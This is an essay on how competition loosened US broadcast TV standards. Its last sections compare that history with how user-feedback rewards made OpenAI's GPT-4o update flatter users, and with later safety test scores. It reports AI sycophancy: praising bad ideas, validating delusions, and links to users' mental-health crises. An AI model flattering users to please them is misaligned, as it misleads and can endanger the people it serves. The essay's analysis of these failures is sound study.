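In the autumn of 1988, the networks aired programmes with unusually strong content, including *Favorite Son*, an NBC miniseries that showed a woman in her underwear tied to a bed. Critics blamed the job cuts. Alan Gerson, who ran what was left of NBC's department, told Time: "We changed the mechanism, but we did not change the standards."

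The order of events supports him for that season. Time found that the networks had written and reviewed most of the bolder programmes before most of the recent cuts. When Gerson asked about the bondage scene, colleagues in California told him they had already approved it. He later blamed the decision on a "mixed message" about the department's place in the company. If he was right, the censors had become less sure of their authority before most of them lost their jobs, a change that staff numbers would not show.

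Gerson's public statements call for some skepticism. In 1989 he defended *Favorite Son* to Christianity Today as an adult drama and said the complaints concerned four or five minutes out of six hours. A year later he told Channels that approving the scene was "not a good decision" and that NBC would remove it from any repeat. The uproar had also helped to persuade Wright to hire more censors, which suggests that the old arrangement had made a difference.

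Morgan Gendel, an NBC programme executive, later had the job of deciding what *L.A. Law* could show. He approved a fairly explicit love scene and the first "goddamn" broadcast on the network. The censors asked him afterwards how he had let the word through. He told *Channels* that he had never thought it was his job to make television tamer. NBC's censors had evidently not changed their standard on "goddamn", but they no longer saw scenes in time to apply it.

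A daytime soap producer gave Time a similar account. He said network censors no longer watched his show regularly, so he now let characters say "My God" and would have allowed "You go to hell", nearly the same line Messerschmidt had held back for a second look in 1970. These are only a few cases, and public taste had changed in those eighteen years. But both men said they had approved, or would approve, things the censors used to stop, which is hard to reconcile with Gerson's claim.

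Programme executives also began to win more of the arguments. John Wells, a producer of ABC's *China Beach*, said he would get requests from a programme executive and, a day later, a note from an appalled censor. He told the censors to take it up with their colleague down the hall, and the answer that came back was usually "Do it." At CBS, which was last in the ratings, Bressan said she would not let her department "be the one to just say no". Traviesas had reported to the corporation so that he could say no, but his successors worried about looking like an obstacle to a hit.

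The censors still won some disputes. A few months after *Favorite Son*, Gerson won a long fight with Warren Littlefield, NBC's head of prime-time programmes, over how much of a woman's bottom *L.A. Law* could show. Fox, the new fourth network, had only three censors and a reputation for crudeness, but it refused to broadcast an episode of *Married... with Children* set in a hotel that secretly filmed its guests. A small department can therefore enforce a standard if it sees the material and its superiors back it, so moving decisions to people responsible for ratings probably mattered more than the number of jobs lost.

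The cuts and the looser programmes also had a common cause in the networks' loss of viewers to cable, video and Fox. ABC's press director conceded to Christianity Today that competition had influenced standards. Gerson denied it, and his colleague Rosalyn Weinman, a former sociology instructor, told Channels that NBC was responding to changes in society. Competition or social change could explain the bolder scenes that censors approved, but neither explains the scenes that programme executives approved despite the censors' objections. Those depended on who made the decision.

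Some of the work moved outside the networks. Los Angeles Times' *TV & VIDEO* (1989) reports that Alice Henderson, a former vice president in CBS's standards department, opened a consultancy in July 1989 that charged producers for advice on what might be acceptable. She could warn a client about a scene but could not keep it off the air.

Schneider predicted in 2001 that the network censor would disappear within five years. In 2025 and 2026 the broadcast networks still had standards staff, who advised on scripts and cleared commercials. The networks keep them partly for legal reasons. Federal limits on indecency apply to broadcast stations but not to subscription channels or streaming services, and a misleading commercial can lead to a lawsuit. The networks publish little about their standards departments' decisions, so outsiders rarely learn when an executive has overruled one.

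## Cable competition and the loosening of broadcast norms

When the network censors were at their strictest, viewers had few alternatives to the three networks. Lumen Learning's *Issues and Trends in the Television Industry* puts the networks' share of prime-time viewing at more than 95 percent until the late 1970s. Markert's *Decline of the Big Three Networks* (2023) puts it at more than 90 percent for much of the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, and at 61 percent for the 1990–91 season. CBS had the highest ratings that season but lost $85.8 million.

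The first losses came in 1977, according to Time, two years after the pay channel HBO began sending its signal by satellite and Sony brought out a home video recorder. By 1990 HBO had 17 million subscribers. Seven in ten homes had a video recorder by 1989, up from fewer than one in a hundred before 1980. Fox started in 1986 and was showing original programmes five nights a week by 1990.

Much of this competition gave the networks no reason to loosen their standards. Some viewers left for news on CNN, sport on ESPN or forecasts on the Weather Channel, and stronger language in a police drama was unlikely to bring them back. The fall in audience share therefore does not by itself show that competition from channels not bound by broadcast standards eroded those standards. Establishing that would also require evidence of what those channels were showing and whether the networks changed their own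 programmes in response.

### Why cable had fewer limits

One afternoon in 1973, a New York radio station played a George Carlin monologue about words that nobody could say on the air. A man complained that his young son had heard it, and the FCC reprimanded the station. The Supreme Court upheld the FCC 5–4 in *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), reasoning that broadcasts enter the home uninvited and that even small children can receive them. The FCC could therefore punish "indecent" broadcasts at hours when children were likely to be in the audience. "Indecent" meant patently offensive depictions or descriptions of sexual or excretory activities or organs.

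This reasoning fits cable poorly, because households choose to subscribe and can cancel. In the 1980s, courts struck down several state and local bans on cable indecency. In 2000, the Supreme Court rejected a federal rule that had pushed sexually explicit channels into late-night hours, reasoning that households could ask their cable company to block those channels.

Most cable channels still had to please advertisers and viewers, as McCreary points out in *Five Filthy Words*, a dissertation on television profanity. Basic cable channels, which come with a standard subscription, earn both advertising revenue and a fee for each subscriber. Ji, Lin and Waterman (2013) explain that in theory this rewards a channel for concentrating on a narrow audience.

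HBO was funded by subscriptions, so it had no advertisers to please. When a viewer switched off a violent drama, a broadcast network lost money that night, but an HBO subscriber who did so still paid the same monthly bill. A programme could therefore be worth the risk for HBO even if it wasn't for NBC.

### Fox and *NYPD Blue*

Fox's stations needed licences, so the indecency rules covered them too. But Fox arrived after the Television Code had ended, and it had few loyal customers to lose, like the newly opened garages in New York's emissions tests. Its comedy *Married... with Children*, which began in 1987, made crude jokes about sex and family life. In 1989 a Michigan mother, Terry Rakolta, persuaded several advertisers to withdraw from the show, but the publicity brought it more viewers.

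ABC's police drama *NYPD Blue* went further in 1993. Its co-creator, Steven Bochco, believed that network drama would lose adult viewers to cable unless it became more adult, and he negotiated with ABC over which words and how much nudity the series could include. Religious campaigners objected before it began, and 57 of ABC's 225 affiliated stations refused to show the first episode. Many advertisers also avoided the show.

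The refusals failed for much the same reason that *The Moon Is Blue* had succeeded without a seal. The 168 stations that aired *NYPD Blue* were enough to make it a hit, so the stations that refused it were giving up a popular programme. Most of those stations eventually carried it, and the series ran for twelve seasons. Bochco's stated reason makes this one of the clearer cases of a network loosening a standard to compete with cable. But it did not set off a race, as hardly any other network drama made nudity a regular feature.

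### HBO, FX and the networks' response

HBO's own dramas challenged the networks more directly after the prison series *Oz* began in 1997 and *The Sopranos* in January 1999. That October, a character on CBS's *Chicago Hope* said "Shit happens", a phrase the networks' censors had kept out of scripted drama. In 2001 Robert Wright, the NBC president who had once questioned why his company still employed censors, sent colleagues and producers a tape of a particularly violent *Sopranos* episode. He acknowledged NBC could not have shown it, and asked what its success meant for network television.

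Basic cable channels were competing for the same viewers. In June 2001 the cartoon *South Park*, on Comedy Central, used the word from *Chicago Hope* 162 times in half an hour and kept count on the screen. FX followed with *The Shield*, about a corrupt police officer, and *Nip/Tuck*, about cosmetic surgeons, which combined sex with graphic operations. FX, which sold advertising, kept the strongest swear words out of *The Shield* although no law required it to. Some sponsors left the series anyway.

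*Standards and Practices* notes that when the broadcast networks followed cable and relaxed some of their own rules, they often attached a warning to the programme. A warning lets a network show material it might once have cut and leaves the viewer to decide whether to watch.

### Advertisers and the market for violence

Advertisers had already shown that they could make the networks stricter in the boycott campaign of 1976–77. According to MacCarthy, the action shows that survived into the 1977–78 season contained less violence. When such shows returned in the mid-1980s, the campaign had ended and the networks were losing viewers. Either change could explain their return. The same tactic could not have worked on HBO, which had no sponsors to threaten.

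In economic terms, the campaign made advertisers bear some of the cost of violent programmes. Hamilton's *Channeling Violence* (1998) compares television violence to pollution. Both create a negative externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. If violent programmes make some viewers more aggressive, their victims bear a cost that doesn't appear in the broadcaster's or the advertiser's accounts.

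Suppose a violent film earns a channel $100,000 more than a comedy would, but adds $150,000 to the costs of aggression and crime. The channel will show the film, although society would be $50,000 better off with the comedy. If most of the harm comes through children, showing the film late at night might cut the harm to $50,000 and the channel's extra revenue to $80,000. Society would then be $30,000 better off with the film. Hamilton therefore considers time restrictions and ratings, which have parallels in pollution control, as alternatives to a ban.

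Even a network with no rivals would ignore the harm from violence if violence earned it more than the alternative. More channels can make the problem worse by letting some of them profit from the minority of viewers who like violence most. Cable seems to have attracted such programmes. A TV Guide count that MacCarthy cites found 1,846 violent acts in one day of television in the early 1990s, with broadcasters milder than cable.

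Congress chose ratings, requiring in 1996 that new television sets include a V-chip, which lets parents block programmes by rating. The industry introduced age ratings in January 1997, and later that year most networks added letters for violence, sex and language. Each network rates its own programmes, so it has some reason to choose milder ratings that will not deter advertisers. Hamilton, in *Television Violence and Public Policy*, warns that ratings like those for films can confuse parents, because they give little information about content, and can attract teenage boys to the programmes they are meant to help parents block.

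### Indecency enforcement after *Pacifica*

For almost a decade after *Pacifica*, the FCC pursued little beyond the repeated use of Carlin's words. It widened its definition of indecency in 1987. Since the mid-1990s, the restrictions have applied from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. A single swear word in a live broadcast rarely led to a penalty until the singer Bono swore at the Golden Globes in 2003. The FCC's staff decided that his remark was not indecent, but the commissioners overruled them in March 2004.

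In February 2004, Janet Jackson's breast appeared for about half a second during the Super Bowl halftime show on CBS. The FCC fined CBS's stations $550,000, and in 2006 Congress raised the maximum fine for each violation from $32,500 to $325,000. Stations had become nervous well before Congress acted. In November 2004 more than 60 ABC affiliates refused to show *Saving Private Ryan*, a war film full of swearing, because they were unsure whether the rule allowed it. ABC had broadcast the film uncut in 2001 and 2002 without a penalty, and the FCC later ruled that it was not indecent.

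In 2008, the FCC fined ABC stations about $1.2 million over a nude scene in a 2003 episode of *NYPD Blue*. It fined only stations in the Central and Mountain time zones, where the episode had started at 9 p.m. instead of 10. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out these fines and the FCC's findings against Fox over swearing at two awards shows, because the FCC had not given the networks fair notice of its stricter policy. The Court did not decide whether the indecency rules were constitutional. The FCC then concentrated on the most serious cases, and in 2015 it imposed the maximum fine of $325,000 on a Virginia station that had shown a few seconds of pornography in a news report.

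### What the content studies found

The best evidence on sexual content on television comes from a series of studies for the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy organisation. In *Sex on TV*, Kunkel, Eyal and colleagues (2005) recorded three weeks of prime-time programmes on each of the four main broadcast networks, in time slots chosen at random over about six months. Trained coders noted every scene with sexual behaviour or talk about sex, using the same definitions as earlier rounds. Each round covered about 260 to 275 programmes.

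| Broadcast prime time | 1997–98 | 2001–02 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes with any sexual content | 67% | 71% | 77% |
| Programmes with talk about sex | 65% | 69% | 76% |
| Programmes with sexual behaviour | 24% | 33% | 38% |
| Programmes with intercourse, shown or implied | 9% | 12% | 10% |
| Average explicitness where there was sexual behaviour (0 = fully clothed, 4 = nudity) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

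Sex became more common on the networks but less explicit. The FCC's crackdown may explain part of the fall in explicitness by 2004–05, but explicitness had already fallen significantly by 2001–02, when the FCC was more lenient. The networks may have decided that jokes and conversations about sex kept viewers without the risks of showing it. Across the ten channels in the wider study, only cable programmes combined intercourse with full nudity.

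The increase is also weak evidence that standards fell. Kunkel and colleagues counted conversations about contraception and sexually transmitted diseases as sexual content, so a responsible storyline raised the total. In the wider sample, the share of programmes about intercourse that mentioned risk or responsibility rose from 14 to 27 percent between 1997–98 and 2004–05. Over the same period, the share of characters having intercourse who were young adults fell from 23 to 7 percent.

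The rise was also not steady. Kunkel and colleagues report that the share of programmes with sexual content across television as a whole went from 56 to 64 to 70 percent, but they left the 1999–2000 season out of the comparison to limit the number of statistical tests. Next TV's *Sexy TV gets safer* gives that season's figure as 68 percent, so the share fell to 64 percent while *The Sopranos* was becoming a success, then rose to 70.

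Violence fits the competition theory less well. *Violence Profile 1967 Through 1988-89* (Gerbner and Signorielli, 1990) found violence in more than 70 percent of prime-time programmes throughout those 22 years, at a steady rate of five to six acts an hour. *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas* (Jamieson and Romer, 2014) counted uninterrupted sequences of violence in 475 hours of hit network dramas. The rate fell from 6.5 sequences an hour in 1972 to 1.4 in 1996, then rose to 3.7 in 2010.

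The two studies disagree about the 1970s and 1980s, probably because they measured different things. Gerbner and Signorielli included threats and covered network drama generally, while Jamieson and Romer counted only physical acts in popular series that were still on sale decades later. But neither found an increase while the networks' share fell from over 90 percent to 61 percent. Viewers who wanted violence could find it on cable, which may have left the networks with an audience that wanted less of it. Programme fashions also mattered, since the comedies and courtroom procedurals of the 1990s showed little violence directly.

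The later rise does coincide with the violent dramas on HBO and FX. The Annenberg Public Policy Center studied 1,476 hours of 33 popular broadcast dramas and found that the odds that violence in them involved a gun rose by 81 percent from 2000 to 2018. However, guns' share of real homicides rose in parallel, so the dramas may have been responding to the news as much as to their cable rivals.

The most detailed figures on profanity come from a campaign group, the Parents Television Council (2015), which compared the first two weeks of the 2005 and 2010 autumn seasons, about 125 hours of network entertainment in each year. Profanity increased by 69 percent, according to the Benton Institute's *Habitat for Profanity*. Bleeped or muted uses of "fuck" rose from 11 to 276, or from one every eleven hours to about two an hour. The group wanted the FCC to appeal against a court ruling that rejected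 the indecency rules, and two weeks is a short sample in which a few new comedies could make a large difference. Even so, the bleeps show that networks were still obeying the rule against broadcasting the word while writing far more jokes that depended on it.

The same group's earlier findings are more persuasive because they went against its usual message. The Washington Times (2003) reported that sexual incidents in Fox's early-evening programmes fell from 9.56 an hour in 1998 to 5.0 in 2002. By then Fox had ended *Melrose Place* and *Beverly Hills, 90210*, two soap operas it had shown at 8 p.m., and their absence could account for much of the drop. Fox had also become an established network with a mass audience to protect.

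### Competition or changing taste

Broadcast language had begun to loosen by the time of *All in the Family*, before cable mattered. Timothy Jay, who has written five books on profanity, argues in *The Christian Century* that "hell" and "damn" lost their power through overuse. The linguist Donna Jo Napoli adds that people are still easily shocked, but by other things, such as racial slurs.

Her example is good evidence that taste affects standards. *All in the Family* used ethnic slurs that a network would probably reject in a new comedy today, even though no law has banned them and cable has been free to use them. Competition alone does not easily explain why the networks became stricter about slurs while relaxing their rules on swearing.

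TV Technology's *PTC Issues Profanity Count* gives increases in profanity from 2005 to 2010 of less than 8 percent at NBC, 38 percent at CBS, 244 percent at Fox and more than 300 percent at ABC. Taste does not explain these differences well, because all four networks served much the same public. The simplest version of the competition theory does not explain them any better. It predicts that the network under the most pressure will loosen its standards most, but NBC had the smallest increase even though its ratings were the weakest of the four for much of that period.

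The two explanations also overlap, because a rival without standards could change public taste as well as take viewers. Viewers who had watched *The Sopranos* were probably less shocked by an occasional swear word on CBS. Wright's tape and Bochco's reasons for making *NYPD Blue* are better evidence of competition than any of the trends, because they show people in the industry treating cable as the reason to reconsider what a network could show. Cable therefore probably sped up a loosening of adult drama that was already under way and had other causes.

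### Broadcast and streaming up to 2026

Streaming services have since become the networks' largest rivals not bound by the indecency rules. According to the ratings company Nielsen, Americans spent more of their television time on streaming than on broadcast and cable combined in May 2025. The indecency rules still applied only to broadcasters in 2026, and broadcast standards still differed from those of cable and streaming. CBS edited the language in the cable western *Yellowstone* when it broadcast the show in 2023, and ABC did the same with the streaming comedy *Only Murders in the Building* in 2024. The same owners offered the original versions elsewhere, so these edits reflect the rules and audience of broadcasting more than any company's view of what is decent.

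Stations could still react quickly to pressure on their licences. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, suggested that ABC stations might face consequences for a remark by the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Two large station owners dropped his programme, and ABC suspended it for several days. The dispute concerned political speech, which the indecency rules do not cover.

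Streaming companies have set some limits without such a threat. In a single month in 2019, Netflix promised to keep smoking out of most new programmes for younger viewers and cut a graphic suicide scene from *13 Reasons Why*, two years after releasing it, citing advice from medical experts. Netflix carried no advertising at the time, so sponsors cannot have forced either decision, though bad publicity may have.

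## How user feedback enters the training and release of AI models

A television network learned from its ratings which programmes people liked, but writers and executives still had to decide how to respond. An AI company can train a model directly on users' approval, so the model may become more flattering without anybody having decided that it should. Users' reactions also help the company choose which version of a model to release. OpenAI used feedback in both ways in April 2025, and as a result ChatGPT broke the company's written rule against sycophancy.

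### From example answers to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text but does not yet behave like an assistant. It first trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or existing models, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Users have little direct influence on this step, although whoever picks the examples may prefer agreeable answers to blunt ones.

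The next step is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI rates them with several reward signals, which are scores used in training to make some responses more likely and others less likely. These signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. In the simplest version, if signal *k* gives response *y* a score of $r_k(y)$ and has weight $w_k$, the total is

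$$R(y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(y).$$

A written rule is then one consideration among several, and a response that breaks it can still score highest if users like it enough. Suppose someone asks about a hopeless business plan. On a main signal that penalises flattery, an honest answer scores 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. On a signal based on user approval, the honest answer scores 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If approval has 20 percent of the weight, the honest answer has the higher combined score, 0.72 to 0.66. At 30 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.69 to 0.68, even though the main signal still has most of the weight.

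OpenAI tests many small changes separately before combining them, which can hide this problem. If two new signals both favour the flattering answer as strongly as approval does, each is harmless alone at 20 percent of the weight. Together they make up 40 percent, and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64.

OpenAI then evaluates the finished candidates. Offline tests use fixed sets of questions to measure mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Experts also talk to each model, a step the company calls a "vibe check". Safety tests can block a release, but in April 2025 they mostly covered harm by malicious users. If no test measures flattery, a flattering candidate scores no worse for it, and the written rule has no effect at this stage unless an expert notices the problem.

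OpenAI runs the most promising candidates in an A/B test with a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they use the product. This is a poor check on a model that has learned to please people, because the test favors answers that get the same reactions the training rewarded.

Managers make the final decision and can release a model despite experts' doubts. If users then complain or leave, the company may change the model's tone or bring back an older model.

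### The update called HH

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI came to release the April update, based on The New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, remembered some colleagues asking why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025 the rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

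Turley was overseeing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. Engineers made many versions and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. The version that did best in A/B tests was known internally as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off. Its replies pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI chose the test results over the team's judgement and finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April.

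Users began complaining right away. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had not relaxed its rule against flattery. According to Fortune, the Model Spec already stated that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them". But the company did not require models to pass a test for sycophancy before release. The Model Behavior team was much like NBC's censors in the late 1980s, who could object to a scene that a programme executive had approved but often could not block it.

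### What caused the flattery

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A fuller account a few days later was more cautious. The HH update had combined changes to the use of feedback, to memory and to how recent its data was, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

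In the employees' simpler account, reported by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams examining HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The two accounts are compatible, but OpenAI has not published how it weighted the signals or a comparison with and without the new one, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from users' clicks alone.

The accounts differ more over what OpenAI knew before the release. The company wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees said that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, at least some staff had identified the problem, and the failure was more that their warning was given too little weight than that nobody had noticed.

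User preferences had shaped GPT-4o well before HH. The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that OpenAI trained the model partly on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices apparently became more likeable but did not improve much on the company's internal tests of science or reasoning.

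People liked HH in the A/B tests, but many hated it a few days later. One possible reason is that testers saw only their own conversations, where a compliment could seem deserved. After the release, people could compare replies online and see that ChatGPT was complimenting almost everybody. The loudest critics may also have differed from the average user, who perhaps enjoyed the praise or didn't notice it.

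Milder flattery persisted after OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. OpenAI described GG's responses as more balanced, but chief executive Sam Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because an even earlier version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding.

Some people continued to have harmful conversations with ChatGPT through the spring and summer. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to it, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. Journalists found these cases individually, so the cases don't indicate how common such crises were or how often flattery contributed. But they were far more serious than the complaints that had led OpenAI to withdraw HH within days.

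### The promise and GPT-5

In May 2025 OpenAI promised that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch. It said it would act on imperfect measurements or its experts' impressions even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to publish more about the known limitations of its updates.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was an improvement. In its system card, the report on test results that OpenAI publishes with a major model, GPT-5 scored 0.052 for sycophancy and GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful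 patterns that developed over a long conversation.

OpenAI had planned to retire GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, but many users found the new model cold and protested. Within days Altman agreed to keep GPT-4o for paying customers. He said the company would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). New users got the stricter GPT-5 by default, but the people most attached to GPT-4o could pay to keep it.

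OpenAI nevertheless continued to tighten its standards. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update on 3 October, made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. By OpenAI's own measure, the update cut responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65 to 80 percent in conversations about mental and emotional distress. OpenAI also began testing whether ChatGPT broke the company's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence. According to Search Engine Journal, the company said it would expect future models to encourage people who relied on ChatGPT for emotional support to seek contact with others.

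A target for frequent use could conflict with users' wellbeing. OpenAI's study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though that does not establish that heavy use caused them. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

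### Code Orange

Later in October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in an urgent message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

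This is some of the most direct evidence from any AI company that competition puts pressure on a behavioural standard. Turley linked OpenAI's difficulties to a model the company had deliberately made less validating. But the goal did not specify how to attract more users, and OpenAI could have met it by making ChatGPT faster or more useful. Its spokesperson said the company aimed for "healthy engagement" and that return visits showed ChatGPT was useful.

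OpenAI made some changes in response to the complaints about tone. By mid-October, customers could choose a personality such as "friendly" or "candid", and Altman had said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". He also planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. A friendly model can still disagree with people, so offering that tone does not break a rule against flattery, but the rule becomes harder to enforce if people choose "friendly" because they want agreement.

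In December Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to delay other products and improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, Newsday reports. His memo also referred to user signals like those that had helped to train GPT-4o, according to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI evidently still considered user feedback valuable seven months after blaming it for the flattery. That need not be a mistake, because feedback also reveals wrong answers and needless refusals.

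Palazzolo and Drew, in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate*, report that ChatGPT had a record 910 million weekly users, short of the billion OpenAI's leaders had wanted by the end of 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) adds that cancelled subscriptions remained a problem. None of this shows that people left because GPT-5 flattered them less. Google's competing models were improving at the same time, and The Decoder reported in February 2026 that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10 percent a month.

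OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite renewed protests. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day. Quiroz-Gutierrez calculates that this could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, but the total would be several times larger using The Times's figure of hundreds of millions. OpenAI had also considered complaints about lost warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It was therefore willing to disappoint GPT-4o's devoted users only after the group had become small and it had made its newer models more appealing to them.

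### Whether the promise held in 2026

OpenAI's August 2026 system card, *GPT-5.6*, is a good test of the 2025 promise. It covers GPT-5.6 Sol, for Plus and Pro subscribers, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model. Each score is the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's policies. OpenAI built the tests from difficult cases, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
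|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, long simulated conversations | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |
| Emotional reliance, long simulated conversations | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Sexual content, general test | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| Sexual content, users under 18 | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Emotional reliance, users under 18 | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Eating disorders, users under 18 | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |

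The most worrying result is for self-harm, where Sol's failure rate in long conversations was 9.9 percent, three times that of the model it replaced. OpenAI acknowledged that the difference was statistically significant but released Sol anyway. It had seen no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance in online experiments, and it said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

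This is close to the situation the promise was meant to cover, where an imperfect measurement shows a problem and tests on users look good. But OpenAI's online experiments in 2026 tested for harmful responses, whereas the A/B tests of HH had measured what users liked. The offline test also used simulated users who tried to provoke failures. Still, dangerous conversations about self-harm are rare, and an online experiment could miss an increase in them unless it was very large. OpenAI considered the behavioural problem before the launch, as it had promised, but went ahead despite a significant decline.

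The scores rose and fell rather than declining steadily. The score for emotional reliance in long conversations fell from 0.987 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.965 for the first GPT-5.5, recovered to 0.988 in May, and fell again with Sol. The score on the general test of sexual content followed the same pattern, though it did not fall with Luna. One explanation is that new training disturbs behaviour that the company then has to repair. Scores for long simulated conversations about self-harm improved with every version from GPT-5.3 to June, and even after the August decline Sol scored well above GPT-5.3's 0.816. Competition could still contribute if it led OpenAI to release new models before finishing the repairs, but the scores alone cannot show this.

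The August card contains no section on sycophancy, the behaviour that led to the promise. OpenAI may still test for it privately, but customers cannot compare the latest models with GPT-5 on that measure. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users consider the flattery as bad as ever. The reporter's own tests suggested otherwise, but there were only five, too few to settle the matter.

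OpenAI publishes test results for emotional reliance, and its GPT-Live voice models did not improve on it. The main model scored 0.82, down from 0.88 for the older voice system, and the smaller model stayed at 0.78. The main model did improve on self-harm, from 0.89 to 0.96, and on illicit behaviour, from 0.74 to 0.97. Of these dangers, emotional reliance is the most closely connected with people's wish to keep talking.

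### Protections for teenagers

OpenAI tightened its written rules for teenagers in the same months that it was trying to win back users. *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (Curry, 2025) describes how the company promised to put child safety first when it released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec. The August 2026 card was the first to include separate tests for this age group. OpenAI also trains its models not to present themselves to teenagers as substitutes for real relationships.

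OpenAI said in September that its new GPT-6 Astra model applied limits for under-18s more consistently. But in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's system card for an October update, GPT-6 Luna reportedly scored 0.904 on sexual content with users under 18, compared with 0.984 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The failure rate on these difficult prompts thus rose from 1.6 to 9.6 percent.

The fall is large enough to be a concern, but it may partly reflect a change in measurement. In August OpenAI warned that results from different system cards are generally not comparable, because it keeps changing its policies, test questions and graders. The October card groups its under-18 results under "safe completions" instead of "disallowed content", so the company may have changed what it was measuring. Chance may also have contributed. In August OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences from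 GPT-5.5 on the under-18 tests, even though the eating disorders score had risen by 0.17, which suggests that some of the test sets are small.

OpenAI runs these tests without the filters that protect ChatGPT users, so a worse score for the model does not necessarily mean that teenagers see more sexual content. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested ChatGPT itself with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its teen mode in August. The testers found that ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay. The institute published its findings on the same day as the October system card, so its tests probably provide little evidence about GPT-6 Luna.

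Other protections worked badly, and some became worse after the launch. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but the parents received no alerts. The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to stop marketing the teen product until it was safe. OpenAI had published stricter rules and scores showing how well its models followed them, but these did not show whether the parental alerts worked.

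### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI released HH without testing for it. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them and not out of compulsion. OpenAI's phrase "healthy engagement" expresses a similar idea.

Anthropic also collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and says it may use them in training. It does not disclose how much weight they have, so the constitution shows what Anthropic wants from Claude but not how often user approval overrides those aims. Anthropic may have less to gain from flattery than OpenAI does. Bloomberg reported that it had been winning customers in coding and among businesses, who are likely to care more about accurate work than a charming chatbot.

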